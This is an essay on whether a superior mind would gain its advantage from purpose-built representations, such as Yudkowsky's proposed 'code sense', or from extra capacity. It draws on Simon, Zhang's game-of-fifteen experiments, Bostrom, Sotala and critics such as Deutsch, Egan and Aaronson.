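# Purpose-built mental representations and the idea of a qualitatively superior mind

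## What a native representation is and how it differs from capacity

A purpose-built mental representation is a way of holding information that fits one subject so closely that a mind with it can immediately see answers that other minds have to work out. For example, a person who glances at a cluttered table immediately sees cups, edges and distances, although this takes an enormous amount of processing, yet the same person needs a pencil to multiply two four-digit numbers. Some writers on artificial intelligence propose that a machine could have the equivalent of a visual system for source code, high-dimensional geometry or molecular structure, and that this would make it qualitatively superior to people. Alternatively, a superior mind might just have more memory, speed and hardware. The evidence comes from psychology, neuroscience, mathematics and machine learning.

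### The same information in two forms

A representation is the form in which a mind or a program holds information. The form determines which information its owner can access quickly and which takes more work. This idea comes largely from Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and psychologist, and from a 1970s debate over whether people think in mental images. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, reconstructs Simon's idea. Two representations are informationally equivalent when either can be constructed from the other without losing information. They are computationally equivalent when drawing the same conclusions from each takes about the same amount of computation. Many representations are informationally equivalent but require very different amounts of computation.

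Waszek gives the example of a university without computers that keeps its student files on paper in a basement, ordered by student number. Archivists can quickly find the file of a student who gives a number, but they must go through the files one by one if the student has forgotten it. So the university reorders the files by name, leaving their contents unchanged. This solves the problem of forgotten numbers, but each new file now has to go somewhere in the middle, and from time to time the archivists must shift whole shelves to make room.

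Replacing the archivists with faster robots would not have solved the problem. Each search would be shorter, but finding a file by name would still take twice as long at a university with twice as many students. Extra speed shortens a task by some factor, while a better representation can change how the time grows as the task gets bigger. The difference would be too small to notice with only three students.

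The archivists could also leave the shelves in number order and keep an alphabetical index beside the door, and the administrators upstairs would notice no difference. On Waszek's reading, Simon defines a representation by the operations it makes fast, however the information is stored underneath. Psychologists reason the same way when they infer the form of a thought from how long it takes. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of solid objects and asked whether one object was a rotated copy of the other. The time people took to say yes grew in proportion to the angle between the two, as though they were turning something in their heads at a fixed speed. What this proves about mental images remained in dispute long afterwards.

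Waszek thinks Simon's account falls short for diagrams and notations on paper because it actually compares representations together with particular ways of using them. That seems right, since alphabetical shelves are quick to search only for someone who knows the alphabet. A native representation, then, is one that makes the relations that matter in a domain available at once, without step-by-step reasoning, to the particular mind that has it.

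### The game of fifteen

Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and each number can be picked only once. The first player to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Simon also used this game, under the name "number scrabble".

Suppose Ann opens with 8 and Bob answers with 5. Ann takes 2. Bob takes 6, which threatens 5 + 6 + 4, so Ann takes 4 to stop him. To find out whether he is in trouble, Bob now has to check the three pairs Ann can make from 8, 2 and 4. Her 8 and 2 need a 5, which Bob has. Her 8 and 4 need a 3, and her 2 and 4 need a 9, and both of those are free. Bob can block only one of them, so he has lost. To avoid this, he would have had to do the sums a move earlier for every number he was thinking of taking, while remembering which numbers had gone.

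Now put the nine numbers in a square:

| 8 | 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 |

Every row, every column and both diagonals of the square add to 15. The University of Kentucky's *Game of Fifteen* proves that no other three of these numbers do. Of the 84 ways to choose three of the nine numbers, eight add to 15, and those eight are the lines of the square. Picking a number is therefore the same as marking a cell in a game of noughts and crosses.

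In that form it is easy to see why Bob loses. Ann marks a corner, Bob the centre, Ann the opposite corner, and Bob a third corner. Ann blocks him in the last corner, which gives her two crosses in the left-hand column and two in the bottom row, with an empty cell between each pair. Bob can block only one of these lines. He should have taken a side cell on his second turn, which is an odd number in the other version. Nothing about adding up to 15 suggests that odd or even should matter, but on the square the even numbers are the corners, and anyone who has played noughts and crosses has some feeling for corners.

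Both versions have the same rules, legal moves and wins, and the same players, Ann and Bob. The psychologist John A. Michon, quoted in ideonexus' *Numerical Tic-Tac-Toe*, called the two games mathematically equivalent but likely to "differ psychologically". Experiments support this. *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes in a Distributed Problem Solving Task* (Zhang, 1993) randomly assigned 80 students to four versions of the game, all run by one program. One group had lines and another had numbers. The other two had large circles with small shapes or coloured dots inside, and won by taking three circles with a shape or colour in common. The computer always opened with an even number and never lost. A student could draw only by taking 5, then an odd number, then blocking, so the setup made Bob's mistake likely. The goal was ten draws in a row within 50 games. The line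 version was clearly the easiest and the number version was among the hardest.

Zhang's explanation is partly that people can see lines but must compute sums in their heads, which uses up memory. Number players also tended to start with large numbers, perhaps because these seem to reach 15 sooner, and this hunch led them away from 5. Line players had a good hunch, since the centre cell visibly has the most lines through it. Putting the information on the screen did not make it native in the version with shapes, which was as hard as the one with numbers even though the winning combinations were in plain view. This was because people have to look for a shape item by item, whereas a colour stands out.

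Everybody grew up with noughts and crosses, but that familiarity cannot explain much of why lines are easier than numbers. Zhang ran the game again with 60 students and a computer that opened with 5, so the safe replies were now even numbers. Lines, colours and shapes were about equally easy, and numbers still took more games.

The form also affected what people learned. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998), in *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, had 90 students each play two of three versions of the game against a computer. Any two even numbers were enough to secure a draw. Some students grasped that rule in a general form, while others found one safe sequence, such as 2 and then 4, and repeated it until they had their ten draws. Students who started with the number version were far more likely to end up with a fixed sequence. This is because a line player can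 count the lines through a cell (four for the centre, three for a corner, two for a side), while a number player has to add a number to every possible pair to learn the same thing. The poor form therefore not only slowed these students down but also left many of them unaware of why their moves worked.

### Capacity, working memory and chunks

Capacity is how much a mind can hold and process at a time. It includes the mind's speed, its number of units, and the computation it can apply to a problem. In people, the tightest limit is working memory, the few items a person can keep in mind and manipulate at once. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) uses figures of seven items for working memory and about five seconds to store one item in long-term memory.

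The items in working memory are chunks, familiar patterns that each take up one place although they have many parts. Simon describes an experiment by R. S. McLean and Lee Gregg, who had people learn 24 letters in scrambled order. Some people saw the letters singly and others saw them in groups of three, four, six or eight to a card. Those who saw groups learned the list in about half the time, and when they recited it, even backwards, their pauses tended to fall between the groups. Strong chess players also get much of their exceptional recall of positions from chunks. Chunks let people hold more in working memory without adding places to it, which is why representation and capacity are so hard to separate in practice.

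Simon also has an exercise that uses the square from the game, upside down. He asks people to memorise it and then say which number is to the right of 3, which is just below 5, and which is diagonally above 3 and to its right. He expects the last answer to take much longer than the first. If people had a photograph of the square in their heads, all three answers should be about equally quick. He guesses that they instead store three lists, one for each row, so that "to the right of" means going along a list and "below" means matching two lists item by item. A player could therefore know the whole square by heart and still not see the columns and diagonals. Simon's theory implies that learning the up-and-down relations as well would take about twice as long, though he knew of no test. A better form therefore uses some of a mind's capacity, just as the archivists' index needs a cabinet and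 someone to keep it up to date.

### Modules and sensory modalities

One could object that Bob's capacity does not stay the same when he moves to the square. His working memory stays the same, but his visual system now searches for lines, checking many places in parallel, so he uses more of his brain on the game than when he was adding. The visual system is a module, a part of a mind specialised for one kind of information. Whether the square helps by putting the game in a better form or by letting him use more of his brain is partly a matter of description, because he can use his visual system this way only when the game is in the right form.

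In this debate, a sensory modality is a module that turns raw input into layers of perceived features, as vision turns light and dark into edges, surfaces and objects. It need not have a sense organ. The proposed "code sense" would be a modality that takes program text as its raw input. Native representations can also arise without such a modality, through practice that builds up chunks or from a well-chosen diagram that the reader knows how to use.

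### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, contains the best-known statement of the claim that a mind could be superior in kind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that split into parts. The third form is quality superintelligence, which EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom's working description is more useful because it doesn't rely on the word it should explain. He describes a mind that can carry out intellectual tasks people cannot do in practice, and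 that need not be better or faster at the things people can do.

Bostrom argues for this by analogy with other animals. They differ from humans in what they can think about at all, and running a dog's brain faster would presumably not enable it to do algebra. He adds that small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills no other animal has, which suggests that the human advantage lies largely in the individual brain rather than in the size of civilisation. He concedes that this evidence is hard to interpret, since such bands inherit language and know-how from many generations. It also doesn't settle whether the advantage comes from form or capacity, because a human brain is both organised differently from a chimpanzee's and much larger.

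His other comparison is with people who function well in general but lack one faculty. Some cannot recognise or hum a simple tune (congenital amusia), and others have specific trouble with social understanding. Such narrow gaps would be odd if general intelligence alone explained these abilities. They look like the result of damaged or missing specialised circuitry, which raises the question of which faculties all humans lack without noticing. This is the better argument that form matters, since these people's memory and speed seem intact elsewhere. But it shows only that a mind without a module loses an ability, not that a new module would give abilities that enough capacity could not match.

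Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds includes both capacity and native representations. The capacity advantages are components ten million times faster than neurons, faster communication, room for many more components and probably better memory. The native representations, though he does not call them that, are powerful dedicated software, comparable to human vision, for domains where people fall back on slow general reasoning. He also grants that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so they differ in what they do well directly, not in what they could ultimately reach. The words "in practice" matter for a similar reason, since the standard reply is that any computer can imitate any other with enough time and memory.

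When a mind does something that humans cannot do in practice, it may succeed because it holds and processes more, or because it holds things in a better form. In a game, one can test the effect of form by keeping the players and rules fixed and changing only the layout, as Zhang did. Whole minds can rarely be compared this cleanly, and chunking makes the comparison harder. To an observer who counts letters, a person who has learned 24 letters as eight groups of three looks just like a person with a bigger memory.

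## The proposal to give a machine a sense for code, geometry or molecules

The idea of a machine with a sense for code goes back to *What is a codic cortex?*, a message Eliezer Yudkowsky posted online in May 2000. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He hoped for an AI that would eventually rewrite its own source code, and he thought it would first need to be able to see code.

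### Seeing code without writing it

Yudkowsky modelled his "codic cortex", or code sense, on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, and meant the comparison to be exact. Someone who looks at a knife sees a sharp edge first and thinks about cutting afterwards. A mind with a code sense would likewise notice simple features of a program first, such as a line that follows a pointer (a stored memory address) without checking that the address is valid. From these it would build larger features, such as how cleanly the program divides into parts. The code sense itself would not write anything, and it could detect that a program was modular without having modularity as a goal.

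A person reading a program that plays noughts and crosses goes through it line by line, works out what each part does, and reasons from there that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of which line does what and ends up reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does. Yudkowsky thought an AI with a code sense would see all the lines and larger features at once, up to the limits of its working memory, so capacity still matters in his proposal.

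He worried that a list of yes-or-no facts about pointers was too rigid to count as perception. He suggested, as one alternative, running each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to get a statistical picture of what the line does.

### A function with an off-by-one error

A ten-line Python function can illustrate how a machine's sense for code might work. The function takes a list of daily rainfall figures, looks for the wettest run of a given number of days, and returns the position where that run starts and its total rainfall.

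```python
def wettest_run(rain, days):
    total = sum(rain[:days])
    best = total
    start = 0
    for i in range(days, len(rain) - 1):
        total = total + rain[i] - rain[i - days]
        if total > best:
            best = total
            start = i - days + 1
    return start, best
```

The function adds up the first run, then moves along the list one day at a time, adding the new day and dropping the oldest, but it leaves out the last day. If the figures are 0, 2, 1, 0, 4 and 5 and we want the wettest two days, it returns the fourth and fifth days, with a total of 4, instead of the last two, with a total of 9.

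The mistake is in the fifth line. Python counts positions from 0, so the last position in a list of six is 5, and `len(rain) - 1` looks like the right place to stop. But `range` already stops one short of its second number, so the programmer has subtracted one twice. To catch this, a reader has to remember both conventions while following the loop, and it's easy to read the line as doing what it should. Testing may not help much. If the list has thirty random figures and the run is one day long, the last day is the wettest only once in thirty lists. A programmer who tries three lists has a nine in ten chance of seeing nothing wrong.

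A code sense of the kind Yudkowsky described would run every line on 1,100 inputs and could record which positions in the list each line reads. At the lowest level, it would show that the function reads every position except the last whenever the list is longer than the run. At the next level, it would show that `total` always equals the sum of the latest run, and above that, that the function keeps the largest of a series of overlapping sums. Someone comparing outputs would catch the mistake in only one list out of thirty, and would need to know the right answer already, while the record of positions shows it almost every time with the same number of executions.

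The code sense would not show that the gap was a mistake, because leaving out the last figure in the list is correct if that figure is always for the current, unfinished day. Yudkowsky assigns that judgement to the rest of the mind, which knows what the function is for.

### Why Deep Blue and a spreadsheet do not qualify

Yudkowsky didn't think existing software had anything like this. An optimising compiler, which rewrites a program to make it faster, picks up some of the same features, but he said the resemblance is like that between the visual cortex and a video game. He also excluded Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue extracted features from one board at a time and, as far as Yudkowsky knew, could not detect a pattern that recurred across the many boards in its search. He added that its representation of the game was the same as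 its goal, so it had no separate perception to form ideas about.

Yudkowsky insisted that a sense has to be part of a larger mind that forms concepts. A spreadsheet doesn't meet this requirement because, although it suits budgets very well, it doesn't help anyone's mind form concepts about them. He thought a sense alone would be helpless, and he even argued that Deep Blue can't be a sense because it wasn't helpless, though he admitted that this doesn't follow by definition. Such a strict requirement makes the proposal hard to test, since one can always say that a successful program lacks the larger mind.

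In Yudkowsky's view, Kasparov doesn't have a chess cortex either. He has an ordinary visual cortex and extremely powerful concepts about what he sees. Yet he beat Deep Blue in 1996 and only narrowly lost the rematch, although the machine examined vastly more positions. This is a difficulty for the proposal. If practice can build such good concepts on a sense that evolved for other purposes, a mind may not need a new sense to see a great deal at a glance.

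### Where a sense sits in the mind

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a draft of a book chapter published in 2007, made the code sense part of a theory of the whole mind. The theory has five layers. The lowest is the machinery, which is neurons in a person and source code in an AI. The second is sensory modalities. The third is concepts, which a mind abstracts from experience and can impose on a mental image, so that someone who knows "red" can imagine red grass. Concepts combine into thoughts, such as sentences, and sequences of thoughts make up deliberation, which a mind uses to explain, plan and design.

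In this theory, information has to flow down through a sense as well as up. Yudkowsky asks his readers to picture a triangular light bulb, and most will quickly see some kind of glass pyramid. He takes this to mean that the detectors that recognise shapes also work in reverse and produce them. He concedes that the neuroscience of the time allowed for this but did not establish it. The downward flow is also how a sense for perceiving code could help an AI write it, since the AI would imagine a program of a certain shape and then fill in the lines.

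Yudkowsky holds that a sense simulates its subject instead of storing facts about it. He compares this with the circuit in a computer that adds two 32-digit binary numbers. A research team that didn't know how the circuit worked might try to list every possible sum, which would take eighteen billion billion entries. The circuit stores no sums because it works on the digits. In the same way, a person who sees one runner overtake another doesn't need a rule to know which of them is now closer to the finish. This is a strong argument that the form of a representation matters, because no realistic amount of extra memory would hold the team's list. But it applies to any good method, including ones that involve nothing like perception.

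He also separates what designers can build in from what a mind must learn. The human visual system comes with machinery for edges, shading and motion but nothing about butterflies, which people learn to recognise by seeing them. A code sense would similarly contain machinery that made famous algorithms easy to learn, rather than a list of those algorithms.

People have to reason deliberately about subjects they have no sense for. In *Re*, a reply to a reader, Yudkowsky (2000) compared programmers with people who regain their sight after long blindness and have to reason consciously about what they see. He concluded that code seems abstract to us but isn't inherently so. With the right sense, the difference between the styles of two programming languages, COBOL and Java, would be as plain as the difference between a smooth texture and a wavy one. Brain research is consistent with his claim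 that people have to reason about code. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* reports that understanding code draws on a network that people also use for formal logic, and that this network partly overlaps with the working memory system. The finding doesn't show how much better people would do with a dedicated sense.

How much work can be done "at a glance" also depends on the hardware. Yudkowsky points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so whatever a person does in under a second takes fewer than 200 steps in a row, however many neurons work in parallel. Computer chips run billions of steps in a row each second, and could run the rainfall function thousands of times in the time a person takes to blink. A machine's representation could therefore be native even if it required an enormous number of sequential steps, as long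 as the machine didn't have to carry them out by deliberating.

### Recognising the same thing twice

Designing a sense requires deciding which features it should extract. Yudkowsky draws on Roger Shepard, the psychologist behind the mental-rotation experiment, who asked why human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. Natural surfaces differ in how they reflect light along roughly five to seven dimensions, so three kinds of receptor can't tell them all apart. But measurements in 622 conditions of weather and time of day had shown that natural lighting varies along only three dimensions. Three kinds of receptor are therefore just enough to correct for the lighting, which lets people see a leaf as the same green at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky concludes that a sense exists to recognise the same thing under changed conditions.

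A code sense would have to recognise the same algorithm in different programs. Yudkowsky's example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program finds a number by calling itself to find the previous two, and another starts at the beginning of the sequence and adds its way up. The two programs look very different, but he wants the AI to see the same algorithm in both, just as people see the same chess pawn whether it is tipped to the left or to the right.

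One problem with this example is that the program that calls itself, in its simplest form, makes well over a million calls to find the thirtieth number, while the other does about thirty additions. In Simon's terms, the answers are the same but the computation is very different, and a good programmer has to see the difference. The pawn comparison allows for this, since people see which way a pawn is leaning as well as that it's the same pawn. But then the code sense would also have to show how much work a program does, which is often hard to find out.

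### What a code sense should throw away

Vision works partly by discarding most of what reaches the eye. For example, a program that controls a robot football team using an overhead camera needs to know where the ball and the robots are, but can ignore the texture of the floor. A wall can be simplified too, because one patch of it is much like the next. Code is harder to simplify, because programmers try to remove repetition and a single character can break a program, as the 1 in the rainfall function did. Some sceptics conclude that a sense for code is impossible, unless the phrase just means being better at logic. Yudkowsky himself accepted that human programming languages make the task very hard. He listed three senses that an early AI might have, for simulated billiard balls, for a Go board and for a simple programming language, and he expected the last to be the hardest to build.

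Defenders of the idea reply that programmers already discard most of what they read. They remember that a routine finds prime numbers, forget how its loops work, and usually know which details will matter later. A code sense could do this systematically by putting pieces of code into boxes, labelling each box with what its code does, and grouping the boxes into larger ones. Labelling them correctly is hard because a routine that finds primes looks almost the same as one that tries to but contains a mistake, and telling them apart takes the close inspection that the sense is meant to replace. The rainfall example avoids this problem because the record of positions happens to preserve the mistake. Other mistakes would need other records, and it isn't clear that a manageable set of records would catch most mistakes.

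Another disagreement is whether the sense should perceive the text of a program or the computation that the text describes. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, is a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A sense for text would need a program that solves the puzzle, while a sense for computation could start from the rules in any form and immediately see that the solution for ten disks contains the solution for nine twice and takes 1,023 moves.

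A sense for computation would be much more powerful, but there's a proven limit to what it could show. No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will ever stop. If a module could turn any program into a form from which the answer could be read off, running the module and reading the result would be such a procedure, so the module can't exist. Changing the representation or adding capacity doesn't remove this limit.

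Yudkowsky's design partly avoids the limit because he never wanted a sense that handles all programs. He thought a sense that worked equally well on every possible piece of code would probably extract the wrong things. The receptors in the eye respond to any pattern of light, but the later stages of vision work only on the kinds of scene that occur in the world. The programs that people write for each other to read are also a small and orderly fraction of all programs. However, such a sense would be open to illusions. Programmers in the Underhanded C Contest competed to write harmful code that looked innocent, which might fool both a human reader and a code sense.

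### The case for building new modules

Yudkowsky compares human programmers to blind painters assembling a picture one pixel at a time, and he thinks this is partly why software is fragile. He put new senses first on his list of advantages an AI might have over people. He thought a sense for code might let an AI program better than people while its general intelligence was still below theirs. Language models have since learned to program without anyone building in such a sense, though training may have given them something that does a similar job.

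Kaj Sotala, then at the University of Helsinki, made the general argument for specialised mental modules in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). He starts from the point that an unrestricted problem has infinitely many possible solutions, and that a system with no built-in biases would get lost among them. Many problems in computer science are impractical to solve in general but easy in special cases with some useful regularity. A specialised module is efficient because it exploits the regularities of its subject. A mind that could redesign itself might therefore build a module for each subject it cared about, and eventually outperform biological minds in every field without better hardware. A better module for designing modules would speed up the development of all the others.

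Sotala also cites a US presidential advisory council's figure that performance on one production-planning benchmark improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounts for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. Better methods can therefore improve performance far more than better hardware on a well-defined problem, but this is a single benchmark, and people found those algorithms by ordinary deliberation.

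Sotala defines a module very broadly, by the form of the information it takes in. Even the logical rule that derives B from "A" and "if A then B" counts as a module, because it only works on if-then statements. Nearly any improvement in method could be a module on this definition, so it's hard to deny that new ones would be useful. The claim that a machine would perceive code as people perceive a room is much stronger, and Sotala treats it as a special case. In its favour he mentions the computer scientist Frederick Brooks, who wrote in 1987 that software is invisible because any diagram can show only a small part of it.

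The limits of organisations help show why Sotala thinks modules matter. A company can hire more people to do more things in parallel, but it can't give its employees a new mental module. Once one digital mind had built a module, it could pass it on to others. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom also counts ease of editing and copying among the advantages of digital minds. Sotala expects better hardware to make new modules much easier to design.

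Children learning to count give some idea of what a new module could add. A two-year-old typically understands "one" and no other number word. The child learns "two" six to nine months later and "three" some months after that, and soon afterwards figures out how counting works in general. A mind with general intelligence but no grasp of number couldn't do mathematics, so it would miss many of the thoughts that science depends on. But children acquire their grasp of number by learning, with help from a list of words that adults teach them, rather than receiving it as a finished module. The example therefore supports at least as well the view that a general learner can build its own representations.

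### Extending the idea to geometry and molecules

Sotala speculates that a mind could have new senses for any subject that human senses don't suit well. High-dimensional geometry and chemistry are obvious candidates. For both, as Yudkowsky does for code, one can ask which changes the sense should ignore so that the same thing keeps looking the same.

For a molecule, one such change is listing the atoms in a different order. A common text notation allows both CCO and OCC for ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and a large molecule can have a huge number of correct spellings. Another is rotation, which alters the coordinates of every atom but leaves the molecule the same. Reflection, however, can produce a different molecule. One form of carvone smells of spearmint and its mirror image smells of caraway, so a sense that treated reflections like rotations would miss an important difference. In geometry,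 the number of such changes grows with the number of dimensions. A solid object can rotate in three independent planes, a four-dimensional one in six, and a ten-dimensional one in 45. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, while an ordinary cube has eight. A sense for such shapes would therefore need a different form from vision and more capacity.

Yudkowsky's remarks about code suggest that molecules are a better candidate for a new sense than arbitrary ten-dimensional shapes. A sense depends on regularities in what it perceives, and the molecules found in nature are a tiny, orderly part of the possible arrangements of atoms. Arbitrary shapes lack this order, so a sense for them would have little to use beyond the rules of geometry.

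## Arguments that capacity, speed or tools explain superiority instead

A mind with senses for code or molecules may be no different in kind from an ordinary mind with more time. Some critics say that a person with pen and paper can already work out anything such a mind could. Others attribute superiority to memory and computation, or expect a good general learner to form the representations it needs without anyone building them.

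### Pen, paper and patience

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes marks on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. A universal version of this machine can, with the right starting marks, carry out any computation that any other computer can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same. Bostrom grants this in a note to his chapter, and a reader in *Superintelligence 5* asks how a quality superintelligence differs from a fast one if people can solve every computable problem very slowly.

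The science-fiction writer Greg Egan says in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) that his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, apart from responding to events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that people with enough patience and "a very large notebook" could similarly understand whatever billion-year-old aliens had to tell them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar argument in *The Singularity Is Far*. A Turing machine can do things that a finite automaton, a simpler machine with no tape, cannot. No further machine surpasses Turing machines in the same way, he argues, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other. He concludes that we could follow much faster minds if history were played in extreme slow motion.

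In a podcast interview that Patel published as *David Deutsch*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that every hardware limit on a brain comes down to speed and memory, and that people can add both. The astronomer Martin Rees believes that aliens may have ideas as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, and that extra hardware wouldn't help us because the aliens' hardware is adapted to those ideas. Deutsch replies that specialised hardware can only be another computer. He says that if someone were born without the part of the brain that does mathematical insight, an artificial device could compute the signals that part would have sent and pass them on to the rest of the brain.

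Deutsch makes a good argument that no mind has to stay inferior forever. But the device he describes is a new module, so the person catches up by getting the missing representation, not by thinking for longer with the old ones. Patel also doubts that anyone can expand a brain's speed and memory so easily.

A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, objects that a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which nobody has. In Aaronson's terms, a brain without a notebook is an enormous finite automaton. Universality therefore belongs to the person and the notebook together, and a lot depends on how fast the person can use the notebook.

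### Four billion steps by hand

ResNet-50, an image classifier that Microsoft researchers released in 2015, takes a small photograph and gives each of 1,000 categories a score. This takes about four billion steps, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A clerk who did one step every ten seconds, which is quick even for numbers of two or three digits, would need nearly 1,300 years without a break.

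The clerk would also make mistakes. One participant in *Superintelligence 5* claims that people are too inaccurate to imitate a Turing machine, and another replies that a careful procedure can get around the errors. The reply is right, but the procedure is slow. If the clerk gets one step in twenty wrong and her mistakes are independent, she can do every step 23 times and take the majority answer. The expected number of wrong steps in the whole picture is then below one, but the job takes about 29,000 years.

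A clerk who follows the same steps as a computer seems to differ from it in speed. A picture with four times as many dots takes both of them about four times as long, and a fast enough clerk would catch up. A difference in method can grow with the size of the task, and it can also appear suddenly. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A faster computer runs the old method sooner, but a better method can suddenly make it practical to find a split guaranteed to be within 15% of the best possible.

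Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) shows that "enough paper" can mean an impossible amount. A finite table listing a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length would let a machine pass for a person. But 26 letters and a space make about 10^143 different strings of 100 characters, while the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. Each extra character multiplies the number of strings by 27.

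The clerk can also look at the photograph. She sees a cat in about half a second, roughly eighty billion times faster than she can reach the same answer by arithmetic. Speeding up her whole mind would not change that ratio, because her eyesight and her arithmetic would speed up equally. A defender of the capacity explanation can reply that she uses far more neurons to see than to multiply, but, as with Bob and the square, she can use those extra neurons only when the task comes in the right form.

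### Whether the clerk understands the picture

After 1,300 years the clerk has a list of scores, and the highest is for category 281. She has to look this up to learn that it means "tabby cat". She did all the work without learning that the numbers came from a photograph. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. He concluded that following the rules isn't enough for understanding.

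Egan's claim that people could come to grips with what the aliens know requires more than an ability to follow rules. In *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, another online discussion, one participant points out that some people could learn to carry out the steps of a universal machine but could never learn linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, even a chimpanzee could be trained to simulate a human brain without becoming any wiser.

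Many philosophers answer Searle by saying that the whole system understands. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* applies this to Einstein, whose understanding would then belong to him and his pencil together. But even if the whole system understands the photograph, the clerk still doesn't, and her notebooks could contain the aliens' ideas without her ever understanding them. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) adds that Searle's story depends on speed, because nobody would mistake a room that answers far too slowly for a Chinese speaker.

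Egan's defenders have a stronger argument when they turn to tools. People invent notations and computer programs, and writing on paper extends their memory and attention. Someone who can reliably get from one equation to the next can follow a proof of any length, line by line, while holding only a few equations in mind. Over the centuries, the clerk might notice that certain blocks of numbers respond to edges, name those blocks, and begin to understand the program. But she would then be succeeding because she had made a better representation, so speed alone would no longer explain her success. People can also use tools to establish results that nobody grasps as a whole. For example, the first proof that four colours are enough for any map relied on a computer to check a huge number of cases.

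A participant in the Egan discussion finds it suspicious that the one threshold that matters should be exactly the level our ancestors needed to invent farming, and thinks there are probably higher thresholds. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the first species to cross any threshold will usually be just above it. But the threshold for computation is also so low that a home computer from 1988 passes it. Passing it is therefore little evidence of what a mind can do in a lifetime.

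### More memory and more computation

On the capacity view, more working memory, more units and more computation are enough to make a mind superior, and richer representations follow from them. One commenter on Egan's interview argues that understanding a complex relationship requires enough working memory to model its parts at the same time.

The game of fifteen shows how extra memory could lead to a better representation. If Bob could hold all eight winning combinations in mind at once, he'd see Ann's double threat without the square. He might also notice that some numbers appear in more combinations than others, and from that he could easily work out the square.

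Another participant in *Superintelligence 5*, though, guesses that our working memory is small because combining the items in it takes so much work. If a mind compares every item with every other, nine items take about three times as much work as five. If it tries every possible order, nine items can be ordered in 362,880 ways and five in only 120, so nine take about 3,000 times as much work. Nobody in the discussion could say which is closer to what brains do, but the work that extra capacity requires evidently depends on how a mind organises its search.

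Equal capacity also doesn't guarantee equal performance. A commenter on Egan's interview says that the chess program Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger than Chessmaster on the same hardware. A player with that advantage can expect to score about ten points in eleven games. The example shows that software matters, but not how much of the difference came from how Rybka represented positions and how much from how it searched.

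### Learners that form their own representations

ResNet-50 learned the values of its roughly 25 million adjustable numbers from labelled photographs, without anyone setting them by hand or describing what a cat looks like. Its first layers came to respond to edges and colours. Supporters of general learning expect the same approach to work in any subject with enough examples, and Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is the best-known version of this argument in AI. ResNet-50's designers did build in one rule, that the same detectors run over every part of the picture, so it isn't a pure example of general learning.

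Deutsch holds a version of this view about people. He regards most abilities as programs that a person can acquire, and says the only reason his friend Brett Hall doesn't speak Mandarin is that he has never wanted to go through the process of learning it. Patel cited a national literacy survey in which more than one in five American adults scored at the lowest level, many of them unable to add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch thought that they too could learn quantum computing, though they might first have to absorb a whole culture. Patel countered that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch answered that an unmeasured factor in their upbringing could explain the correlation. Patel's argument is stronger, because an unmeasured cause could explain away almost any result.

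The disagreement with Yudkowsky and Sotala is smaller than it seems. If a general learner ends up with a native representation, the dispute is only about whether a designer or a training process made it. That difference matters when examples are scarce. Universality also doesn't guarantee that the learner can find a good representation in reasonable time. In *Superintelligence 5*, a participant imagines giving an unlimited computer to a monkey that knows it wants bananas but has no idea what program to run. Bostrom's speed superintelligence would be better placed than the monkey, though Wilks (2019) finds it odd to conclude that it could produce the other forms of superintelligence.

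### Why form and capacity are hard to separate

Most people can't remember the eighteen digits 101000100111001110 after one reading. But someone who has learned a one-digit name for each of the eight possible groups of three binary digits can store the row as 504716, which takes up six places in working memory instead of eighteen.

Using the code also takes memory, because the person has to hold a whole group of digits while finding its name. Someone with room for only two digits has to work in pairs and remember nine names. Someone with room for four can use a code with sixteen names and has to remember only five for the whole row. More memory therefore allows a better code, which frees memory for finding larger patterns. A small initial advantage in capacity could grow this way into what looks like a difference in kind.

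Changing the material can help show whether a person's advantage comes from capacity. If someone's memory is extraordinary for digits but ordinary for letters, the advantage probably comes from a way of encoding digits. Computers allow cleaner comparisons because one can run the same program on faster hardware, or a new program on the old hardware. But faster machines also make people willing to use methods that once took too much computation. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* wonders how much of the apparent improvement in the quality of machine learning comes from this.

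### What each view predicts

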